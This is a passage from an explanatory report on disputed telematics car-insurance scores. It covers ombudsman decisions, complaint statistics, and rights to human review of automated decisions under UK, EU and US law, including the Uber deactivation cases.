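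West Bay lost largely because its own earlier quality check had treated drift and impossible speeds as reasons to discard data, and it could not explain why they mattered in one month and not in the next. The Financial Ombudsman Service told West Bay to waive its charges, cover the broker's fees, refund any overpayment with 8% simple interest and pay Mr F £250. West Bay also had to clear any negative credit markers, provide proof of any no-claims discount he had earned and change the databases to show that he had cancelled the policy himself.

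Comparing a reading with the car's top speed catches only extreme errors. If the device had wrongly recorded Maria at 95 mph, the manufacturer's figure would not have helped her, and she would have needed another record of the same journey.

### When a second source agrees

The speed reading in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5700299* was more plausible, and the policyholder, Mr K, lost. About a month after his policy began, Accredited told him that his car had done 62 mph in a 20 mph zone. A family member had been driving. The policy allowed Mr K to ask for a review of any speeding event and promised to remove the event if the company had made a mistake.

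He argued that the car could not have accelerated from 20 to 62 mph in the space available. He believed the measured stretch was about 200 metres or less, and after walking the road he put it nearer 150. Accredited's side said it was 320 metres or slightly more.

Constant acceleration is a = (v² − u²) / 2s, where u is the starting speed, v the final speed and s the distance. Going from 20 mph (8.94 m/s) to 62 mph (27.72 m/s) over 320 metres therefore takes an acceleration of (768 − 80) / 640, or about 1.1 m/s².

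| Distance for going from 20 to 62 mph | Acceleration needed | Time from 0 to 60 mph at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 320 m | 1.1 m/s² | 25 seconds |
| 200 m | 1.7 m/s² | 16 seconds |
| 150 m | 2.3 m/s² | 12 seconds |

Almost any car could do it over the longer distance. The ombudsman measured the road with an online mapping tool and agreed with Accredited. Mr K's own maps also showed 0.2 miles, or about 320 metres. Even if the map had rounded up from 0.15 miles, the stretch would still have been about 240 metres long.

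The table assumes that the car accelerated along the whole stretch. If it reached 62 mph halfway and then braked, it would have had to accelerate at about 2.2 m/s², even on Accredited's measurement. Many ordinary cars can accelerate that quickly, going from 0 to 60 mph in 12 seconds, so Mr K's argument would still have failed. To show that the reading was impossible, he would have needed the right distance and performance figures for his own car.

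Accredited also had speed data from the car's own systems, which it had checked against the satellite data. Mr K said that satellite positioning was unreliable in the area, but an error in the satellite position does not change the speed that the car itself measures. The ombudsman noted that the road was straight, near a seafront and apparently free of tall buildings that could block signals. He had also read evidence from the head of data at the company that ran the policy, who had investigated the challenge in depth. The decision reports the comparison of the two sources as Accredited's account, and the ombudsman himself checked only the place and the distance.

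By then, Mr K had ended the policy himself to avoid having to declare a cancellation. This cost him a £50 cancellation fee, £40 for the device and £60 of the set-up fee. The ombudsman sympathised with his feeling of being trapped, but found the charges reasonable because Accredited had shown them to him before he bought the policy.

Accredited won another case despite doubts about part of the data. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5602010*, it accused Mr S of driving at 46 mph and, shortly afterwards, at 35 mph where the limit was 20 mph. When he disputed both readings, the company that had arranged the policy conceded that the satellite data for the second were questionable but stood by the first. Mr S argued that one bad reading proved the device was faulty.

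This looks like Mr F's argument, but the result was different. West Bay could not explain why it had kept data that looked like the data it had discarded. In Mr S's case, the company explained why the first event was probably right and the second probably wrong, and the ombudsman was satisfied. The published decision does not give that explanation, so readers cannot judge it. A brief loss of signal could well spoil one reading without affecting another taken a few minutes earlier, but someone would still have to show that the signal was good for the earlier one.

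An insurer's technical team can also be wrong when it vouches for its data. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5700000*, Ms H received repeated demands for extra premium because of low scores. The insurer's team eventually accepted that it could not rely on the data, possibly because of how the box had been fitted, and she received an apology and £150. She fitted a second box and soon got another demand. This time the team said the data were reliable. The broker, IGO4, repeated this to Ms H, who spoke at length to someone who could not look into the data any further. The Service upheld her complaint against the insurer in a separate decision but cleared IGO4, which had only passed on what the team told it.

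### Warnings, timing and the design of the score

Most of these drivers disputed a particular reading, but Mr B, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5931993*, objected to his score as a whole. Admiral rated his driving as poor, although an earlier insurer's box had not, and the rating stayed the same when he changed how he drove. He also objected that Admiral penalised him for journeys that began before its night-time period and ended within it.

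Admiral replied that it scored the data cumulatively. If the score were a simple average, a driver with 90 trips at 40 points would reach only 45 after ten careful trips at 90 points. The ombudsman found cumulative scoring reasonable and said that Admiral had commercial discretion over how it scored the data. He also noted that the figures Mr B had seen did not necessarily show where he had been penalised. Admiral had found no anomalies, and Mr B had not reported a fault while he was insured. Mr B had cancelled the policy himself because he feared Admiral would do it first, so he had to pay the £160 fee.

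Dr A won his case because nobody had adequately explained his score of zero for acceleration. Mr B had only a general suspicion of the device and an objection to the formula. An ombudsman who leaves the design of the score to the insurer is unlikely to uphold a complaint that the formula is unfair to night-time drivers.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5704974*, timing counted against the policyholder, Mr O. Admiral warned him about his driving three times in September and October 2023 and cancelled his policy in November. The telematics box had recorded 307 braking events, 430 acceleration events and 36 night-time journeys in 39 days. He complained roughly a year later. He said that the car had stood unused for around a month before he scrapped it, but the last recorded event, on 19 October, came more than a month before the salvage agent's letter of 24 November. The data also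 placed many of the events near his home and showed that the car covered 709 miles between 4 and 19 October.

Mr O also mentioned a clutch problem, which the ombudsman accepted might have affected the data. The ombudsman thought Admiral could probably have tested the box if Mr O had questioned the scores when the warnings arrived, but it was now too late. Mr O had missed Admiral's cancellation email because it went to his junk folder, and he was moving house when the letter came. None of this was Admiral's fault, so he lost. A driver who waits to question the scores can therefore lose evidence that might have helped, while the insurer keeps the scores.

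Drivers also take a risk when they ignore a warning they think is wrong. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5001712*, a driver insured by Aioi Nissay Dowa ignored texts about speeding because he believed he was not speeding. The ombudsman found that the evidence did not support him and that he should have heeded the texts.

A warning can also come too late to be useful. The Financial Ombudsman Service examined this problem in the case of Mr L, the customer whom Hastings seemed to encourage to make extra journeys. His score had to stay above 30. In the early hours of 8 March 2025, a 16-minute journey produced five speeding events, four "distraction" events (an unlocked phone moved while the car was moving) and five "tapping" events (someone touched the screen). Hastings warned him on 11 March that his score was getting low. On 20 March it told him the score had fallen below 30 and it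 would cancel the policy.

Mr L was abroad from 11 to 21 March, so he could not have improved his score by driving, but the ombudsman found that the data from 8 March had already triggered an automatic cancellation. Hastings explained that it downloaded data in batches, so it may have based the warning on older figures. The ombudsman still upheld the cancellation because the policy required the score to stay above 30 at all times and Hastings' data team had confirmed the readings. The trip had earned five stars for acceleration, braking and cornering. These ratings fitted Mr L's claim to be a skilled driver, and the ombudsman saw no reason in them to think the data were wrong.

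The outcome of Mr L's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a driver should have a reasonable chance to improve, because his warning came too late to help him. Miss W won partly because she had no warning. The difference may be that her score included an incorrect event and Advantage had led her to expect plenty of notice, whereas Mr L's data appeared sound. These cases suggest that a missing or late warning strengthens a driver's complaint most when the data is also wrong.

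### Why the cases cannot give an error rate

There appears to be no recent count of telematics complaints. The last public figure is an estimate of 600 to 700 complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) in the year to March 2018, reported in Insurance Age's *FOS reveals "600-700" complaints on telematics insurance last year* (2018). Bodyshop Magazine's *FOS reports telematics complaints* notes that the ombudsman had no separate category for these complaints and could not give an exact number. The article called the level low because there were more than a million telematics policies, which works out at about six or seven complaints per 10,000 policies. This rate doesn't show how often scores were wrong, because it covers only complaints made to the ombudsman.

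Newer complaint figures cover all car and motorcycle insurance. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) gives 13,400 complaints in the year to March 2026, down from 14,100 a year earlier. The Service's *Quarterly complaints data Q1 2026/27* (2026) gives 4,096 between April and June 2026, compared with about 2,800 in the same months of 2025. The Service upheld 33% of the car and motorcycle cases it resolved that quarter, but these include disputes about the value of written-off cars and delays in paying claims, so the percentage is not evidence of how often telematics scores are wrong, or of anything else about telematics.

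Young drivers are a closer match, since they often buy telematics policies. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received more than 1,200 car insurance complaints from drivers under 25 in 2025, most commonly about cancellation, but it does not say how many involved telematics. Some telematics complaints do not involve a wrong reading. For example, students have lost their policies because they left their cars at home when they went to university and the insurer received no driving data.

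Complaints can also rise without any change in the scores. In LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*, the Financial Ombudsman Service attributes higher demand across its work partly to pressure on household budgets and partly to consumers' use of AI, which can make a complaint easier to explain.

Many errors never reach the ombudsman because the insurer concedes first. Auto Express' *Black box car insurance slammed as malfunctions and complaints rise* describes a driver whose box recorded 106 mph in a 30 mph zone, at a place she could have reached only by travelling 120 miles in less than a minute. Her insurer admitted the results were "bogus". Another insurer deleted a young woman's low scores after her father spent hours on the phone and asked for the exact times of the journeys.

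A third driver in the same article, Cydney Crean, had time-stamped footage of her car on her driveway at the times it was supposedly speeding. After the magazine intervened, her insurer blamed inconsistent data on the change to British Summer Time but still maintained that she had been speeding. Both claims could be true, because if the box's clock was an hour out, the footage would prove that the recorded times were wrong without showing what the car was doing an hour earlier or later. The insurer fitted a new device, halved the remaining balance of her premium and offered her £150.

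The published decisions come from a small and unusual group of drivers, who noticed a problem, complained, failed to settle with the insurer and usually took the case to an ombudsman. Drivers have no reason to complain about errors that raise their scores. A rejected complaint doesn't prove that the data were right, since Mr O's was rejected without his box being tested. A complaint may also be upheld as much for unclear terms as for a false reading.

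How well an insurer handles complaints also affects how many cases reach the ombudsman. Suppose two insurers each produce 1,000 wrong scores a year and every affected driver complains. One insurer corrects 950 of the scores and the other corrects 500. If all the remaining drivers go to the ombudsman, the second insurer will have ten times as many cases as the first, although both produced the same number of wrong scores.

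## When can a person demand that a human reconsider a score?

A British driver can complain to her insurer, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, no matter how the insurer reached its decision. Data protection law also gives her a separate right to have a person intervene, but only for certain decisions. This right matters most when an insurer's system refuses or cancels cover before anyone at the company has looked at the case.

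### Decision, effect and automation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out three conditions for the right to human reconsideration in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The right applies if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved in it. EU law has nearly the same conditions, though the British guidance has no authority there.

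The ICO reads "decision" broadly, to include any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. It excludes the application of a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A driving score is closer to another of the ICO's examples, a lettings platform that uses payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" to decide who may rent a property. An insurer might still use the exclusion to defend a policy that ends automatically after two events of more than 30 mph over the speed limit, since a person chose the rule. But the insurer's system has to infer from sensor readings how fast the car was going and on which road, whereas checking a card's type requires no judgement about its owner.

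A trip score that only appears in an app may also be a conclusion in this broad sense, but it has little effect until the insurer acts on it. If another company calculates the score, the score itself may count as the decision, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit agency's score can be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The ICO suggests judging whether an effect is significant by looking at the person's finances, including the "provision or denial of insurance", and at their choices, with dynamic pricing as an example. Neither the statute nor the draft guidance sets a monetary threshold.

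A cancellation should qualify easily because it ends a contract, which is a legal effect, and the driver may have to declare it to other insurers for years. A refusal usually qualifies too, because a driver can't legally use a car on the road without insurance. An insurer could argue that the driver can buy cover elsewhere, but this argument is weaker if the other insurers buy the same score.

A small premium change is harder to classify. An extra £2 a month would hardly affect most drivers, while the £858 that Accredited demanded in the case described earlier would affect nearly all of them. Monthly repricing makes this harder still. Suppose a policy costs £100 in the first month and then rises by 3% every month. No increase looks significant when assessed separately, but the twelfth payment is £138 and the driver has paid £219 more over the year than she would have at the original price.

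The same price change can also affect some customers much more than others. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they are confident that they can separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't. A motor insurer rarely knows which customers would have to give up their car over another £15 a month, so on this advice it should let all of them challenge the increase.

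The last condition is that the decision is solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved in it. Some insurers automate such decisions, as the Maryland survey and Mr L's cancellation showed. The ICO says human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system isn't enough, and occasional spot checks aren't either, since they leave some decisions unchecked. The reviewer also needs real authority and the relevant evidence.

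In one of its examples, the ICO treats a bank's automatic credit limits as solely automated decisions, even though a person reviews a case if the customer objects. An insurer therefore can't avoid the rules on such decisions by offering a human appeal after it has cancelled a policy, since the rules already require one.

| Outcome | Is there a decision? | Is the effect significant? | Is it solely automated? |
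|---|---|---|---|
| Premium rises by £2 a month | Yes, if the system evaluated the driving | Probably not, unless increases add up or the driver can barely afford the policy | Yes, if the system reprices without anyone examining the case |
| Refusal | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the website refuses at once |
| Cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the notice goes out before a person has properly assessed the data |

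Companies can misjudge how automated their decisions are. Inside Privacy summarises an ICO report on recruitment, for which more than 30 employers volunteered information between March 2025 and January 2026. Many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that often no human was meaningfully involved. The report didn't cover insurers, and the volunteers may differ from other employers, but it is still a reason to ask for evidence when an insurer says its staff make the final decision.

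### Article 22 in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains suitable protections, or based on the person's explicit consent. Regulators enforce the article. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

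Insurers can most easily argue for the contract exception. A telematics insurer with 100,000 customers can't have its staff watch every trip, so it has a good case that automated scoring is necessary. Its case for automated cancellation is weaker, because cancellations are much rarer than trips and a person could check the data before each notice goes out. Consent must be freely given, but a young driver who can't afford any policy without a telematics box may feel that she has no real choice.

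An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the driver obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She doesn't have a right to a different result. If a reviewer examines the trips and confirms the cancellation for good reasons, the insurer has complied with Article 22. The article doesn't apply if a competent person was in charge of the original decision.

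Under Article 16 of the GDPR, a driver has a separate right to ask the insurer to correct inaccurate data about her, however small the effect and whether a person or software made the decision. If the app recorded a bus journey as her driving, she can demand a correction even if her premium rose by only £2. But Article 16 doesn't help a driver who accepts that the data are right and wants a person to consider why she was speeding.

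The EU hasn't yet amended Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would remove the argument that automation is unnecessary because an insurer could easily have a person check each cancellation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the package. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, after which it would negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

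### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a cancellation from 2025.

Article 22A defines significant decisions and solely automated decisions. Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, and Article 22C contains the safeguards. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which decisions count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore decide whether a given kind of premium change counts as significant.

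For ordinary driving data, the main difference is that a British insurer no longer has to meet one of the three EU exceptions. It can rely on its legitimate interests, for instance, if they outweigh the effect on the driver. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The insurer must give the driver information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If an insurer cancels a policy automatically, a driver with an EU insurer could argue that it should never have automated the decision, while a British driver will usually have to argue that the insurer did not provide the safeguards or that the decision was wrong.

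The rules are stricter for "special category" data, which include health data. An insurer may base a solely automated, significant decision wholly or partly on such data if the person has given explicit consent. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the data must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. British law has such a condition for insurance, which can cover health data but has its own requirements.

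Whether data count as health data can depend on where they come from. A life insurer that raises a premium because a wristband recorded an irregular pulse is using health data. A car insurer that estimates fatigue from the length and time of a trip probably isn't using health data, but it would be if it measured the driver's heart rate instead. If a driver sends a hospital record to explain why she was speeding, that record is also health data. The restriction on automated decisions would not stop a person from considering it, though the insurer would need a lawful reason to hold it.

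The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the previous version will remain available until the new one is final. Insurers therefore have guidance written before the law changed and a draft that may still be revised. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027.

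### The AI Act and the insurance supervisors

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk of their uses. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. A life insurer that uses an AI system to set a customer's premium from wristband data will therefore have duties, such as ensuring data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, that a motor insurer using the same technique on braking data will not have.

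The stronger reason for treating life and health insurance differently from motor insurance is that life and health scores depend on sensitive data, and people who lose such cover through illness may be unable to replace it. The difference is hard to justify by the effect on the customer, because a motor policy may cost a young driver far more than life insurance, and driving without cover is illegal. Even for life and health insurance, the Act applies only if the model counts as an AI system, and it isn't settled whether a traditional Poisson regression does.

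The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI part of the Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for life and health insurance pricing. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and came into force in July.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that used the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the final decision based on the system's output, but it doesn't include a right to have the decision reconsidered. A life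 insurance applicant who finds an error in the explanation still has to use data protection law or the insurer's complaints process to get it corrected.

It isn't obvious whether an applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. The article is outside the chapter with the postponed duties, so she could argue that it already applies. The insurer could answer that the rules defining a high-risk system are in that chapter, and that until they apply there is no high-risk system to explain.

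For motor and home insurance, supervisors have to rely mainly on existing insurance law. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) explains how that law applies to AI in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* of 6 August 2025, addressed to national supervisors. The Opinion covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including motor telematics pricing. It deals with fairness, data, documentation, explanations, human oversight and security. EIOPA expects more of insurers where the risks are greater.

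The Opinion creates no new requirements, so a driver can't use it to demand a review from her insurer. But her national supervisor can use it to ask the insurer how staff oversee the scoring system, and the answer may affect thousands of customers who never complain.

### Rights in the United States

The United States has no federal law that corresponds to Article 22. Credit-reporting law lets people dispute some of the data that insurers buy from outside companies, but other rights depend on the state.

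AB 311, the telematics bill that failed in California in 2026, would have let drivers dispute the data. Insurers would have needed drivers' consent, and would probably have used the data from one six-month period to set the price for the next. According to the Los Angeles Times, drivers would have received feedback in real time and could have disputed it, and state regulators would have had access to the scoring algorithms.

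Besides the privacy objections, opponents argued that the bill violated Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that regulates car insurance prices and guarantees good drivers a discount of at least 20%. The state's insurance department complained that the bill shifted responsibility for compliance from insurers to telematics vendors without giving the department enough power over the vendors. A legislative analysis put the cost to the state at tens of millions of dollars a year, the Los Angeles Times reported. The bill failed, so Californian drivers gained no right to challenge a telematics score, though their premiums are not based on telematics.

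Two other Californian measures give no right to have a person reconsider an insurance score, though they are easily mistaken for one. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reports that the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law, but with very different thresholds. The Californian regulations cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance. A separate law, SB 354, does cover insurers. From 1 July 2028, Californians will be able to ask an insurer for access to their personal information and to correct, amend or delete it, according to Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026).

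Colorado comes much closer to letting people demand that a human reconsider a score. Its SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and applies to important decisions from 1 January 2027. *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (National Law Review, 2026) lists insurance among the areas the law covers. The law applies to technology that processes personal data to produce predictions, rankings or scores, if the result "materially influences" the decision. After a denial, a termination or significantly worse pricing, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then ask for a correction and for review by a trained person with authority to override the system.

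It seems Colorado's new law would protect a driver whose insurer cancels her policy because of her score, but insurers may be exempt. The 2024 law treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms, so a driver would have to check the new law's exemptions before relying on it.

According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, a price difference qualifies only if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter the person's access to the service. An extra $2 a month would not do that, but an extra $150 might if the driver could no longer afford the policy.

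Colorado's test for automation is easier to meet than Article 22's. If an experienced employee properly examines a driver's data, agrees with the low score and cancels the policy, the GDPR gives the driver no right to a further human review, because a human made the decision, but Colorado might, because the score still influenced it. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the October 2026 draft of the state's rules went further by presuming that a score materially influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it, though the company could try to prove otherwise.

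The Colorado right also has limits. A company must offer human review only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that opinions, predictions and scores are not open to correction. A driver could ask the insurer to correct a record that lists her as the driver when she was a passenger, but not a score of 45. It is less clear whether she could have "aggressive turning" corrected, since the sensor reading is a fact and the label is closer to an opinion. An outdated speed limit is a fact about the road, not about her, so she may have to raise it in the human review instead.

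Enforcement is uncertain as well. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, so a driver can't sue under it if her insurer ignores her. The state adopted final rules in November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI then has 28 days to ask a federal court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and so may be unable to enforce drivers' rights when they take effect on 1 January.

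| Law | Explanation | Correction of data | Human review | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes, for significant, solely automated decisions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for life and health insurance | No | No | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Under a separate article | Yes, for significant, solely automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
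| California SB 354 | Access to data only | Yes | No | From July 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, within 30 days | Facts but not scores | Yes, where commercially reasonable | From January 2027, but enforcement may come later |

Many other American rules cover how insurers govern their systems but give customers no way to challenge the result. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state regulators, issued a model bulletin that calls for insurers to have a written programme for managing AI. A regulator can ask to see the programme, but a driver can't use it to have her cancellation reviewed. A Colorado law requires audit logs and governance records for AI used in reviews of health coverage. These logs could be valuable evidence in a dispute, but the requirement to keep them doesn't give customers a right to a review.

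### Whether the right is worth its cost

The most practical reason for a right to challenge a score is accuracy. The driver often knows something that the insurer's system can't detect, such as what the signs on Miss W's road showed. A correction can also benefit other customers who use the same road. But challenges improve accuracy only if reviewers remove more errors than they introduce.

Fair procedure matters even when the score is right. Mr K lost his case, but without a chance to challenge the reading he would have had to take Accredited's word for the length of the road. A right to challenge also makes someone answerable for the decision. But a legal right to human intervention would have little value if the insurer could satisfy it with a conversation like Ms H's, with someone who had no power to investigate.

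Businesses object mainly to the cost of the rules and the time they would need to prepare. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, told Colorado's Department of Law that parts of the October draft were unworkable in practice. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the Chamber that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The criticism about the missing figures is fair, but the Chamber's position would be stronger if it offered its own estimate.

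A hypothetical insurer with 100,000 telematics policies would spend £150,000 a year on reviews, or £1.50 per policy, if 5% of its customers challenged a decision each year and each review took 45 minutes of staff time at £40 an hour. If 23.6% of customers challenged a decision, matching the share of Maryland policies whose telematics factor raised the premium, the cost would be about £7 per policy. If each of those reviews also took four hours because a specialist had to examine the raw data, the cost would be nearly £38 per policy. Some insurers could reasonably call that too much for disputes over a few pounds.

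The significance threshold limits this cost by reserving human review for the decisions that matter most. Insurers can handle smaller disputes more cheaply, for example by letting drivers mark a trip as a passenger journey in the app. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some commenters at the Colorado hearing asked for more flexibility in correcting data and rerunning decisions. Financial firms also worried about duplicating their duties under credit law, while consumer advocates warned against weakening people's rights.

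Delay is a more serious objection when the driver really is dangerous. Colorado's October draft would have required companies to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. If an insurer expects a driver to cost it £3,000 a year in claims, keeping her insured for another 14 days adds about £115 in expected claims, part of which her premium covers. A wrongful cancellation could easily cost her more than that in higher quotes. But delay is harder to justify if the car has repeatedly done 100 mph in a 30 mph zone, because the people she might injure bear part of the risk. An insurer could review such extreme cases within a day or two, before the cancellation takes effect.

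An individual right to review is least useful against small errors that affect many people. If one wrong speed limit adds £4 a year to the premiums of 20,000 drivers, they overpay £80,000 a year between them, yet none has suffered a significant effect and few would bother to dispute £4. The insurer's own checks and a supervisor's inspection of those checks are both more likely to find the error than a driver's demand for human review.

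## What must a reviewer be able to do for an override to be real?

The ICO's draft guidance sets five conditions for meaningful human involvement in a decision. A person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They also need enough training to understand the system, and should consider the data behind the decision. The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it to every decision they make about someone. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026), so the Commission will settle the final wording.

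Timing is the easiest condition to check. If an insurer's system emails cancellation notices overnight and staff read them the next morning, the review comes too late, because the drivers already have the decision.

A reviewer can have authority over a decision without influence over its outcome, or the reverse. For example, she may have written authority to stop a cancellation but use software that can't hold back the notice. An engineer who can hold it back may not have permission to do so.

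A motor insurer's reviewer should know that a satellite position can jump to a neighbouring road and that a passenger may have tapped the driver's phone, but she doesn't need to know how to fit a Poisson model. The ICO warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge its results. An insurer can make this easier by showing the reviewer the components of a score and the events behind them, rather than only a total such as 58.5.

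A reviewer needs time to examine the data, which the ICO's list doesn't mention. A reviewer who handles 200 cancellations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She could read the score and perhaps a list of events, but she couldn't compare a trip with a map.

In one of its examples, the ICO treats an HR manager as meaningfully involved when she issues a lateness warning after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The example would be more helpful if it included what she looked at and whether she ever decided against a warning, because a manager who approves every flag within seconds could also claim to have reviewed the data.

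### Spot checks, and reviews before and after a decision

Suppose an insurer's system cancels 1,000 policies a year, 100 of them wrongly, and staff examine a random 5% before the notices go out. They will see 50 cases and, on average, catch five of the 100 wrongful cancellations. The spot check gives the insurer a rough estimate of its error rate. But nobody examines the other 950 cases, so those decisions are still solely automated.

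The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers were self-reported, and "checking" could mean anything from a full review to a weekly sample, so we can't infer from them how many decisions meet the five conditions.

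The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which the person affected can ask for afterwards. The ICO wants much the same qualities in the reviewer in both cases, but a reviewer handling a challenge must also consider any new evidence from that person.

The two reviews therefore catch different errors. Before a cancellation, the reviewer has only the insurer's data, though she can still notice an implausible reading, such as a small hatchback doing 125 mph. After a challenge, she may also have dashcam footage or a photograph of a road sign, but by then the driver may already have bought a more expensive policy elsewhere. Spot checks can't replace the second review either, because the driver has to be able to start it.

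### Uber's reviewers in court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on requests for information by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains, the court held that the right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions, so it had to decide whether Uber's human review was meaningful.

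Uber said that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated, and two employees on that team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this procedure as meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq.

The appeal court disagreed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but Uber had not shown that this was much more than a purely symbolic act. It had not spoken to the drivers or heard their side. There were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. WageIndicator's summary of the result contradicts this account by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but the EU agency Eurofound also records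 that the court found the reviews symbolic. Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case succeeded, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

The two-person rule did not help Uber, because two people can approve a flag as easily as one. An insurer in the same position should be able to show cases in which a reviewer questioned the data, asked the driver for an explanation or rejected the system's proposal. The judgment depended on what Uber could prove, so it doesn't require a company to interview everyone. The drivers won information, but not the return of their accounts.

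Ola's case was closer to insurance scoring. The court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work and fares automatically, according to a campaign group's press release quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such a score can influence many small decisions that no one reviews.

Temporary measures also need review. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber had automatically deactivated accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. According to a press report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company denies having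 automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. Even if Uber is right on both points, a driver could lose income before anyone had looked at the case. An insurer creates the same problem if it suspends cover before anyone reviews the case.

### What the AI Act adds

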